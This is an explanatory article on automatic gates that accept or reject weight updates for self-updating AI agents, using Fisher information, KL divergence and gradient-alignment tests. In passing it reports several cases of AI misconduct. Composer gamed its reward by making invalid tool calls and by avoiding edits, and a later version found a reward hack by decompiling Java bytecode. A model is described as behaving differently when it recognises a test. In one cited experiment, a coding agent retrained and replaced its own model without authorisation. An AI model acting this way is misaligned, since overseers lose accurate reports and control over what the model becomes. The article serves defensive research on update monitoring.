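# Deciding whether a self-updating AI agent should accept a weight update: Fisher-information, influence and gradient tests

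## What a self-updating agent is and what the gate has to decide

A self-updating agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for people and whose weights keep changing after release. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network (billions of them in a large language model) that determine which output follows which input. In most commercial models, they stay fixed between versions. The developer trains the model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it, then collects data for the next version. In a self-updating agent, the weights are not frozen, and what users accept, undo or complain about becomes training data within hours or days, so next week's model will have different weights from today's.

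When an agent's weights change several times a day, people don't have time to study each change, so an automatic procedure, the *gate*, decides whether it goes live. The gate's input is a *candidate update*, a change to the weights that the training system has computed but not yet put into use. It is an open question whether numerical tests on the update are a sufficient basis for this decision. Most of the evidence concerns only parts of such a gate, and comes from defences for fine-tuning, laboratory studies of poisoned data, and small learners that check their own updates.

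### Learning in the weights versus keeping notes

Many products seem to learn while their weights never move. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, ordinary software has stored a note and pasted it into the prompt. When an assistant answers from a company handbook, a search step has fetched the page. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) locates the practical difference in repair. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody yet knows how to cut a harmful pattern out of the weights reliably. (An operator who kept last month's weights can go back to them, at the price of everything useful the model has learned in between.)

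Self-updating still has a clear appeal. An assistant whose weights were frozen in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake that a user corrected days earlier.

Weight changes do not need a conventional training pipeline. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a 27-billion-parameter model inspect its own weights and graded answers, then write corrections directly into the weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports a gain of 6.6 percentage points on 490 maths problems new to the model. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, notes that self-repair worked better in larger models. Such an edit has no batch of training examples behind it, so a test that traces an update back to its examples could not be used.

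Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments from September 2026 in which a coding agent was given a routine maintenance job. The agent retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of itself, though nobody had told it to train anything. An agent with write access to its own weights can bypass a gate, because the gate can only check updates that are submitted to it.

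### Why an evaluation done before release expires

Safety evaluators test a model and write a report, and the developer ships the same model. If the model then learns from its users, they end up using later versions that no evaluator has tested, and the report covers only the original. Much regulation also assumes that the model stays fixed.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant. As security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, it gets better at exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses a request. Most are honest professionals in a hurry, so a model that trains on user satisfaction learns to comply when users push back, and its refusals weaken without any attacker. The assistant might also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more carefully there than elsewhere. Continuous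 testing does not fully solve the problem, because the tests can become part of the data the model learns from.

These are thought experiments, with no measurements behind them. It is hard to dispute that a report on one set of weights is not a report on another, but how quickly a report becomes outdated is an empirical question. A model that barely changes may fit its old evaluation for a long time, which is why there is interest in measuring the change. One remedy on the Initiative's list is a basic form of gate called a "drift bound", which caps the distance between the live model and the evaluated one and requires a fresh evaluation whenever the model exceeds it. In January 2026 the Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, but two months later a company described it running in a commercial product.

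### One loop in operation: Composer

The company is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The editor took the name Grok Build at the end of November 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor's in-house coding model is Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science), describes how the live model feeds its own retraining. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries things and a numerical reward determines which attempts the training system encourages.

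A cycle starts in the editor, where software records what people do with Composer's work. Cursor distils billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions into rewards, which the training system uses to compute a change to all of the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version, or *checkpoint*, through its evaluation suites and replaces the old version if the engineers see no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because training works best on data from the same model that is about to change, and old data raise the risk of optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps.

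Cursor ran an A/B test, serving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users at the same time. Edits that stayed in the user's codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error bars, and the first two measures are very close to what the loop rewards. The figures are therefore decent evidence that the loop improves what it is designed to improve, but they are not evidence either way about its effect on refusals, security or anything else.

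The loop also went wrong twice. Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote could not count against it. It drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, so the habit is hard to spot in any single conversation. Nothing in the reward counteracted this drift, and without intervention the editing rate fell steeply. The engineers changed the reward after noticing the problem. They credit monitoring with catching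 it, not the evaluation suites, which suggests that versions with the habit had already passed the suites.

The post names only one of those suites, CursorBench. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a set of coding tasks from the engineering team's own sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines in the reference solution. Cursor also uses smaller tests of behaviour, such as how the model handles ambiguous requests or interruptions. One of them checks that the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question, so a model drifting towards never editing anything would score well on it.

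The published gate is a set of behavioural evaluations. Jackson and colleagues mention no test based on information theory, weights or gradients. The technical report uses the KL divergence, a measure of distance between models, as a penalty that keeps the model close to a comparison model during simulated training, but not to decide whether to release a finished update.

Later announcements don't describe a live training loop or a numerical test on updates. These include Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that automated monitoring agents found new reward hacks in simulated training, including one in which the model decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. *Introducing Grok 4.6* mentions testing before and after deployment. Tech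 Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded in July that Cursor had removed its documentation for Composer 1.5, the version in the A/B test. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs on Composer 1.5's successors.

### The vocabulary of an update

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives tiny numbers, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The sum is the answer's *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and more negative for less likely answers.

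Take an invented agent that, on a request to clear out a folder, asks for confirmation with probability 0.9 and deletes at once with probability 0.1. Now a training example arrives in which immediate deletion was what the user wanted. The *loss* is a number for how badly the model fits its training data, and for plain text it is the negative log-probability: here −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A *training step* moves all weights a little the opposite way:

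$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. Reinforcement learning uses the same machinery, except that the steps raise the log-probability of the model's own actions that earned a good reward and lower it for those that earned a bad one. Suppose that after some steps the agent deletes at once with probability 0.3. The loss on the example has dropped to 1.20, and by the lights of training this is progress.

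*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With $P$ for the old probabilities and $Q$ for the new,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For the folder agent, this is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; base 2 gives bits). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The order matters, since swapping old and new gives 0.15.

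Using such a measure on a real agent requires an *anchor model* and a *reference set*. The anchor model is a fixed, evaluated version of the agent against which the gate measures change. If the gate compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, a long run of small losses could go undetected. The reference set is a collection of trusted examples of behaviour to preserve, on which the gate computes its tests. The gate can miss changes in behaviour that these examples don't cover. If no prompt in the set resembles a request to delete files, the measured distance may stay close to zero despite the folder agent's new habit.

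Composer's loop changes every weight. Researchers often use a *LoRA adapter* instead, which takes fewer computing resources. Training leaves the main weights frozen and adjusts only a small low-rank addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 block has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. As long as the adapter is kept separate from the main weights, removing it undoes the update.

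Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, built a small system with most of these parts. A 7-billion-parameter model reads a stream of encyclopedia passages and writes each into its weights, with no documents to look up afterwards. For every passage in the training phase, the model proposes ten different sets of layers to change. The system trains a LoRA adapter for each proposal and scores each candidate update by the model's accuracy on questions about the new passage, minus a penalty for accuracy lost on questions about earlier passages. The earlier passages and their questions serve as a reference set. But the system can't refuse an update. In the training phase it always commits the best of the ten, even if all ten do damage, and in the evaluation phase the model makes a single proposal, which the system commits without scoring.

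### Four answers and two errors

A gate can *accept* a candidate update, and the new weights go live as computed. It can *shrink* the update by applying only a fraction of the change, which makes sense when the direction looks right but the size does not. The smaller update needs its own test, because a harmful change can still do harm at half size and a network does not respond in proportion to its weights. The gate can *hold* the update for a person to review, but in a five-hour loop, the live model may no longer be the version for which the training system computed the change by the time the review is finished. Or it can *reject* the update, but unless someone removes the data that produced it or repairs the reward, the next cycle is likely to propose much the same change.

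A *false acceptance* lets a harmful update through, and a *false rejection* blocks a useful one, such as an update that would have taught the agent about March's new library. For any given test, a stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If the gate rejects every update, the model never changes and the money spent on training is wasted. At Composer's top speed, the gate makes this decision about 1,750 times a year, so even a small error rate per update can add up to many errors.

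Harmful updates have three causes, and each needs a different remedy. The first is *poisoned data*, where someone plants examples that teach the model something harmful or false. If a product trains on its users' sessions, any user could do this. Finding and deleting the planted examples fixes the problem. The second is a *faulty reward*, where there are no planted examples to delete. In both of Composer's hacks, the users were honest and their sessions genuine, but the scoring was wrong. The third is a *side effect of harmless data*. The examples and the reward are fine, but the same weights produce many behaviours, and training on one disturbs another. The folder agent is an example of this if the user in the training example wanted the files deleted and the agent's new haste carries over to users who did not.

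### Testing the change instead of examining the model

The gate could use three kinds of numerical test. Distance tests measure how far an update moves the model's behaviour, using KL divergence and Fisher information (a matrix describing how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in the weights). Direction tests measure gradient alignment, which is whether the update's gradient and one from trusted data point in a similar direction. Influence functions estimate how each training example used for the update would affect a chosen measure of the trained model.

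An examination, by contrast, runs the updated model on tasks and scores the results. The scores are easy to interpret because they directly measure performance, such as whether the code works. But an examination can miss changes in the probabilities of less likely responses. The folder agent's most likely response was to ask for confirmation both before and after the update, so an examination that checks only the most likely response gives full marks both times. Yet the probabilities shifted by 0.12 nats, and immediate deletions tripled in live use.

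Exams can also leak into training data. Cursor's July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, reports in a footnote that an old snapshot of the company's codebase was accidentally included in that model's training data, giving it an unknown advantage on CursorBench. CursorBench is the only exam that Jackson and colleagues name in Composer's gate. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. Tests on probabilities have the same flaw if their reference set is made of recognisable exam questions.

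Distance doesn't indicate whether an update is good or bad. Suppose a reckless agent used to ask for confirmation one time in ten and now asks three times in ten. Its update also measures 0.12 nats, exactly the same as the harmful update, so a gate that used only distance would have to treat the two alike.

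## Measuring how far an update moves the model: Fisher information and KL divergence

The gate needs to measure how much an update changes the model's answers, which is the KL divergence between the old and updated models on the reference set. The total distance the weights have moved is nearly useless to the gate, because a large change in one weight can leave every answer the same while a tiny change in another alters many of them. Fisher information converts a movement in the weights into an approximate KL divergence without running the updated model.

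### From weights to behaviour

The derivation starts from the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. It has one entry per weight, giving how fast the log-probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ rises as that weight goes up. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, defines the Fisher information matrix as the average of the score multiplied by itself:

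$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[s\,s^\top\right], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x).$$

The prompts come from the reference set, and the model generates the answers. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared score of one weight. The off-diagonal entries show whether two weights tend to make the same answers more or less likely. A weight that affects only the answers to requests missing from the reference set gets a diagonal entry near zero, so the gate would allow almost any change to it.

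Suppose the folder agent from the previous section has only one weight, the log-odds of deleting immediately, and its deletion probability is $p = 0.1$. The score is $1-p$ when the agent deletes and $-p$ when it asks, so its average square is $p(1-p) = 0.09$.

Now let $d$ be the update. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is the average of $\log p_\theta(y|x) - \log p_{\theta+d}(y|x)$ over the old model's answers. Expanding the second logarithm in a Taylor series gives

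$$\log p_{\theta+d} \approx \log p_\theta + s^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. Putting this into the average leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[s]^\top d \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[H]\, d.$$

The first term vanishes. The average score is $\sum_y p \,\nabla \log p = \sum_y \nabla p = \nabla 1 = 0$: probabilities always total 1, so whatever a weight change adds to some answers it takes from others. For the second term, differentiating $\log p$ twice gives $H = \nabla^2 p / p - s s^\top$. The average of $\nabla^2 p / p$ is zero for the same reason as before, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[H] = -F$. Hence

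$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d,$$

with an error that involves only third and higher powers of $d$. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument to protect old tasks while an agent learns new ones by reinforcement. Swapping the old and new models gives the same quadratic term, as Martens points out, so the asymmetry of the KL divergence fades as updates get smaller.

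If the folder agent's deletion probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, its log-odds rise by about 0.106. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00051 nats, and the exact value is 0.00052. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.30, the formula gives 0.082 nats and the exact value is 0.116. Even in this tiny model, the approximation is almost a third too low for a change that a user would notice.

### Spending a budget of 0.002 nats

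Suppose a model has two weights, with

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the gate accepts any update that costs at most 0.002 nats. A change of $(0.01, 0)$ costs $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$, so the gate rejects it. A change of $(0, 0.5)$ is fifty times as long, yet it costs $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.00125$ and passes. A gate that looked only at the length of the change would have ranked them the other way round.

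A gate can also use the formula to calculate how far to shrink a rejected update. The KL divergence grows with the square of the update's size, so multiplying the update by $\sqrt{0.002/0.005} \approx 0.63$ lowers the divergence from 0.005 to the limit of 0.002, but only if the formula holds at that size.

### The score test

The same matrix yields a test on the training batch before the training system has computed any update. Let $g$ be the sum of the scores of $n$ examples. (The gradient of the loss is the same thing with the sign reversed, which makes no difference here.) If the examples looked just like the model's own answers, $g$ would average zero, by the cancellation above, and its covariance would be $n$ times the Fisher matrix for one example. Writing $F$ now for that total over the batch, the score statistic is

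$$T = g^\top F^{-1} g.$$

In large samples, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight, so its average under chance alone equals the number of weights.

For a batch of 100 examples in the two-weight model, the total matrix is diag(10,000, 1). By chance, $T$ would average 2 and exceed 6 only one time in twenty. A gradient of $(100, 0)$ gives $T = 1$, which is unremarkable, but a gradient of $(0, 10)$ gives $T = 100$. The shorter gradient is alarming because the second weight ordinarily has little effect on the model's answers, and here all 100 examples push it in the same direction.

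The chi-squared threshold depends on assumptions that a language model in production doesn't meet. The model has to be correct, meaning its current weights could have generated the ordinary data. The examples have to be independent, but a single user may contribute dozens. There also have to be many more examples than weights, or an $F$ estimated from them has no inverse. Engineers can make $F$ invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but then the textbook threshold no longer applies and they have to find one by experiment.

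Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui (2021), in *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines*, used this statistic to build a monitor for learning systems, motivated partly by chatbots that learn from users. For each test, they trained a small text model on the subtitles of two television seasons joined end to end, and checked whether the model changed at some point along the way. The seasons came from two polite shows (*Friends* and *Modern Family*) and two rude ones (*The Sopranos* and *Deadwood*). The version that tests all the weights together detected every shift in rudeness, but it also gave false alarms on 27 of the 32 pairings where rudeness had not shifted, probably because the shows differ in topic as well. A version that looks for a change in only a few weights reduced the false alarms to 11 of 32. A high $T$ is good evidence that the text has changed, but the change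 may not be one that matters.

### Steps too long for the formula

The quadratic formula is least accurate for rare behaviour. *The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (2026) gives the example of an answer with a probability of 1 in 2,048 and a KL budget of 0.1 nats. Because the answer is so rare, its Fisher information is tiny, and the formula allows an enormous step. That step has a true KL divergence of 12.6 nats and makes the answer almost certain. Keeping a tenth of the budget in reserve only lowers the divergence to 11.6 nats. The Fisher information in this example is exact, so the error comes entirely from using a quadratic approximation for such a large step. This matters because many behaviours a gate should catch, such as an agent deleting files unasked, are rare in the anchor model.

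The Fisher approximation also underestimated drift in a real language model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, randomly nudged the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model within small fixed ranges and compared the measured drift with a prediction from the diagonal of $F$. The prediction was about 16 times too low at an eighth of the permitted range and 383 times too low at the full range. Under the formula, nudges eight times larger should produce 64 times as much drift, but the measured drift grew by a factor of roughly 1,500. The missing off-diagonal entries are an unlikely cause, since their contributions cancel on average when the nudges are independent and random. Higher-order terms are a more likely cause, at least for the larger nudges. Trained updates are not random, so the factor of 383 can't be assumed to apply to them, but it is a good reason not to treat a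 Fisher budget as a guarantee.

The remedy is to choose a step using Fisher information, then use the actual KL divergence to decide whether to accept it. *Hierarchical Response Preservation for Continual Adaptation of Zero-Shot Graph-Text Models* (2026) does this for models that match text to networks of linked items. The method picks each step partly using the Fisher matrix, shrinks it until the actual KL divergence is small enough, and checks two budgets before accepting it.

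Even the real KL divergence must be computed carefully. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard routine in PyTorch, the most common software for training networks, is least reliable when the two models are nearly identical. In a comparison of one model run in two slightly different ways, the routine was off by more than 600% in two common number formats, while a calculation from the model's raw output scores (its logits) stayed within 0.05%. With a budget like 0.002 nats, the standard routine's rounding error could determine whether a gate accepts an update.

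### Versions small enough to use

A full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for correcting facts in a language model, changes only one block of about ten million weights, but even that block's full matrix would have about $10^{14}$ entries.

A gate can measure how far one finished update $d$ moves the model without building the matrix $F$, because $d^\top F d$ is the average of $(s^\top d)^2$, where $s$ is the score of an answer. The anchor model answers the reference prompts, and the gate takes the inner product of each answer's score with the update, squares it and averages the results. A system has to approximate $F$ when it must store the matrix to steer training or invert it for the score test.

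**The diagonal.** The usual choice is to keep only the diagonal, one number per weight. It goes back to elastic weight consolidation, which is also the historical source of using Fisher information to protect old knowledge. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), as a way to stop a network from losing one task while it learns the next. They added a penalty to the new task's loss:

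$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL approximation derived above, with the off-diagonal entries set to zero. It discourages changes with a large approximate KL divergence during training, whereas a gate can reject them afterwards. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) applies the same penalty to LoRA adapters and still keeps only the diagonal entries.

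Dropping the off-diagonal entries assumes that each weight acts independently. Suppose two weights have similar effects, each with a diagonal entry of 100 and an off-diagonal entry of 90 between them. Increasing both by 0.004 gives a KL divergence of 0.00304 nats, but the diagonal estimate is only 0.0016. A gate with a limit of 0.002 would therefore accept an update whose divergence is about 50% over the limit. If one weight increases by 0.004 and the other decreases by the same amount, the divergence is only 0.00016, but the diagonal estimate is still 0.0016, which is ten times too high. With a thousand such weights all moving together, the estimate could be too low by a factor approaching a thousand.

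Even a good estimate leaves a trade-off between protecting old behaviour and learning anything new. *GAIN* (2026) reports results for elastic weight consolidation on GPT-2 Large, an older and fairly small language model, as it learned one subject area after another through LoRA. Without the penalty, the model improved by 24.3% on new areas and got 11.7% worse on old ones. A mild penalty cut the forgetting to 3.3% and barely reduced the gain on new areas. With the strongest penalty, the model improved by 11.7% on old areas but by only 14.7% on new ones.

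*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) gives a reason to expect this tension. Zhang and colleagues ranked the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by Fisher information before training it on maths problems. The top 1% contained 47% of the weights with the largest training gradients, compared with 1% for a random choice. Training only the top 0.1% still gave 85% of the improvement from training every weight. The weights with high Fisher information seem to be the ones through which the model learns, so a tight limit on how far an update moves the model will tend to block useful updates too. Both results come from reinforcement learning on one small model, though they also tested the link in distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model's assessment of its answers.

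**Blocks.** A less drastic approximation keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and discards those between layers. Even one layer's block is usually too large, so engineers replace it with a Kronecker product, a way of building a large matrix from two small ones. One small matrix summarises the layer's inputs and the other summarises the error signals passed back through it during training. For the 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in the previous section, this means storing about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. *OptRot* (2025), which uses this chain of approximations to compress language models, acknowledges that the result can be inaccurate and justifies it by the computing resources saved.

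The Kronecker version of the Fisher matrix ignores any connection between the inputs a layer receives and the errors it makes. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) measured how similar tasks were in the output layer of an image classifier, using both the exact Fisher matrices and a version that ignores this connection. The two sets of similarity scores were negatively correlated. The experiment did not test how well the approximation measures the size of an update, but anyone using it to decide whether to accept updates should check it against exact values on their own model.

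**The empirical Fisher.** $F$ is defined using answers drawn from the model, but many programs take another shortcut and use the answers recorded in the dataset. The result is called the *empirical Fisher*. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that, despite its name, it is not an estimate of $F$. The two agree only if the model is correct and has seen enough data for its size. When a large network fits its training examples almost perfectly, the scores on those examples shrink towards zero and so does the empirical Fisher, however sensitive the model remains.

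This error is a particular problem for a gate because its reference set consists of approved answers. Suppose every recorded answer for the folder agent is a request for confirmation. The score of that answer is $-0.1$, so the empirical Fisher is 0.01, nine times smaller than the true 0.09. The gate would then underestimate the KL divergence from a move towards deletion by a factor of nine. Kunstner and colleagues note that drawing one answer from the model for each prompt instead gives an unbiased estimate of the true matrix with the same amount of computation.

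van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the diagonal for elastic weight consolidation in small image classifiers. One of them, which popular software libraries use, adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so that opposite gradients cancel. On the harder of two benchmarks, the exact diagonal gave 84.9% accuracy, the empirical version 83.3% and the batched version 83.4%, against 69.5% with no protection at all. An exact calculation on only 500 examples reached 84.6%, so using fewer examples did less damage than changing the definition. On the easier benchmark all five did equally well once tuned, but the batched version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A threshold tuned for one version of $F$ therefore means nothing for another.

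### STABLE: three gates on one language model

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tests a gate similar to the one described here on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The gate computes the KL divergence directly, without a Fisher matrix. Each candidate update is a LoRA adapter trained to teach the model the contents of one short passage. The reference set consists of questions about passages the model has already learned.

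Hoy and Celik tried three alternative budgets:

- **Exact match:** accuracy on the reference questions, as judged by another language model, may fall by at most 7 percentage points.
- **Bits:** the model's average surprise at its own answers may rise by at most 0.08 bits per token, which corresponds to giving each token about 95% of its earlier probability.
- **KL divergence:** the updated model may differ from the one before by at most 0.7 bits per token, measured on answers that the updated model writes.

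If an adapter exceeds its budget, the gate uses binary search to find a scale between 0.1 and 1 that fits, with five evaluations per edit. If even the smallest scale exceeds the budget, the gate rejects the edit. Each gate was tested in 12 runs of 8 edits, with the first edit in each run ungated because there was nothing yet to forget.

At the end of a run, Hoy and Celik compared the edited model's accuracy on each of the eight passages with the original model's, and added up the eight differences. They ran two evaluations per gate with different thresholds, and the main text shows only the better one. The appendix has both:

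| Gate | Threshold | Summed accuracy gain | Final drift, bits per token | Accepted / shrunk / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7% (main text) | +0.397 | 1.39 | 43 / 41 / 0 |
| Exact match | 10% | +0.330 | 1.46 | 51 / 33 / 0 |
| Bits | 0.08 (main text) | +0.216 | 1.35 | 34 / 50 / 0 |
| Bits | 0.06 | +0.147 | 1.84 | 23 / 59 / 2 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 (main text) | +0.154 | 1.56 | 60 / 15 / 9 |
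| KL divergence | 0.5 | −0.201 | 1.46 | 42 / 25 / 17 |

The exact-match gate gained the most, although the drift was comparable. Its main-text run and the stricter KL run ended about equally far from the original model, but the exact-match run had learned something, while the KL run had become worse than a model with no edits. This fits the point that distance and quality are different. However, the exact-match gate had an advantage because it checks accuracy on earlier passages, and the final score is largely accuracy on those same passages.

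The gains are also smaller than they look. In their conclusion, Hoy and Celik give the best result as 40%, but that is a sum over eight passages, or about 5 percentage points per passage. The standard errors on the individual accuracies run from roughly 5 to 10 points, so the results are at most weak evidence for the ranking of the gates. None of the tables includes a model that merged every adapter without a gate, so the experiment can compare three gates with one another but can't establish that any of them is better than no gate.

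The KL budget of 0.7 bits per token (about 0.49 nats) was very loose, at four times the shift that tripled the folder agent's deletions. It also applied to each edit separately, which allowed the final drift to reach more than twice the limit.

Hoy and Celik left extreme KL values out of their drift averages. Those values typically came from single tokens that were almost impossible under the earlier model and likely under the updated one. Leaving them out is reasonable for an average, but a gate should keep them, because a nearly impossible action becoming likely is about the clearest warning available.

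### When distance is the same as harm

A KL budget limits harm directly in one case. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that if a model meets its developer's safety goals exactly before fine-tuning, the loss on each goal afterwards equals the KL divergence on that goal's prompts. The divergence has to be measured on those prompts, which may look nothing like the data in the update. A gate that measures drift only on coding tasks can get a low reading even when the model no longer reliably refuses harmful requests.

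Every deployed agent starts out with faults, and fixing them is much of the reason for updating it. The budget limits how much behaviour on the reference set can change in one update, whether the change is good or bad. Repairing a fault in the anchor model therefore uses up the budget too, as with the reckless agent in the previous section.

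## Checking which way an update points: gradient alignment

A distance of 0.12 nats could mean that the folder agent has become more reckless or more careful. To tell the two apart, a gate needs a *trusted loss*, which measures how badly the model does on trusted examples, such as refusals of harmful requests. The gradient of that loss gives the direction of weight change that worsens trusted behaviour fastest. The gate can check whether a candidate update moves with that direction or against it.

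### The first-order rule

Let $L_T$ be the trusted loss, $g_T$ its gradient at the current weights and $d$ the candidate update. A Taylor expansion gives

$$L_T(\theta + d) - L_T(\theta) \approx g_T^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss. For a small enough update, the first term dominates. If the update is a single training step on new data, then $d = -\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, and the trusted loss changes by about $-\eta\, g_T^\top g_{\text{new}}$. A positive inner product between the two gradients means that both losses fall together. A negative one means that learning the new data damages the trusted behaviour. Researchers often report the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients. Most training software rescales gradients before applying them, so a gate that has the finished update should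 use $d$ itself.

Suppose the trusted gradient is $(3, 4)$, the new data's gradient is $(2, -4)$ and the step size is 0.01. The inner product is $6 - 16 = -10$, so the trusted loss will rise by about 0.1. If the gate rejects the update, the trusted loss stays where it is and the model learns nothing. Halving the update limits the rise to about 0.05, but shrinking it further cannot make the trusted loss fall.

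*Projection* removes only the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the trusted one:

$$g'_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}^\top g_T}{\|g_T\|^2}\, g_T = (2,-4) + 0.4\,(3,4) = (3.2, -2.4).$$

The inner product with the trusted gradient is now zero. The loss on the new data still falls, at 80% of the original rate.

*Re-weighting* changes how much each example contributes to the new gradient. If that gradient is the average of $(4, 0)$ and $(0, -8)$, the conflict comes entirely from the second example, whose inner product with the trusted gradient is −32 (the first has +12). Weighting the examples by 0.8 and 0.2 produces $(3.2, -1.6)$. The trusted loss then falls by 0.032, and the new data's loss falls at 64% of the original rate.

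### From forgotten tasks to harmful data

David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced this test in 2017 as part of *gradient episodic memory*, a way to stop a network from forgetting old tasks. The method stores some examples from each task. If a new gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient on any old task, the method replaces it with the nearest gradient that conflicts with none of them. A-GEM, a successor that needs less computation, pools the stored examples, so the correction becomes the projection above.

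Simpler methods proved hard to beat. Chaudhry and colleagues reported in 2019 that training on a tiny store of old examples alongside the new ones was surprisingly effective. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combined this kind of replay with gradient alignment, without projection, in models of up to 6 billion parameters that learned one language after another. Every 500 batches, the training system kept only a tenth of the accumulated weight change, which in theory favours weights at which the gradients of different batches agree. Both replay and this added step made learning more stable. The system shrank every accumulated update by the same factor, without testing whether to accept it.

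Federated learning produced a method closer to an accept-or-reject test. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on private data and send their weight changes to a central server, which never sees the data. In FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server also computes its own update on a small trusted dataset. It ignores any participant's update whose cosine similarity to the server's update is negative, and weights the rest by their cosine similarity. Filters like this can wrongly reject or underweight honest participants with unusual data, because their updates point in unusual directions.

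*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied projection to fine-tuning services, where a provider trains a model on a customer's data. The customer's data was 1,000 film-review sentiment examples, some replaced with harmful questions and answers, and the provider had 100 trusted safety examples. The cosine between the gradients on the two datasets was 0.02 when the customer's data was clean, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was.

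The cosine has the right sign, but its values are small. If it falls linearly between the first two measurements, it turns negative only when about 7% of the data is harmful. Yet 5% harmful data was enough to make an undefended Gemma-3-4B give unsafe answers to 35% of harmful prompts. A gate that checks only the cosine of the whole update could miss an attack of that size.

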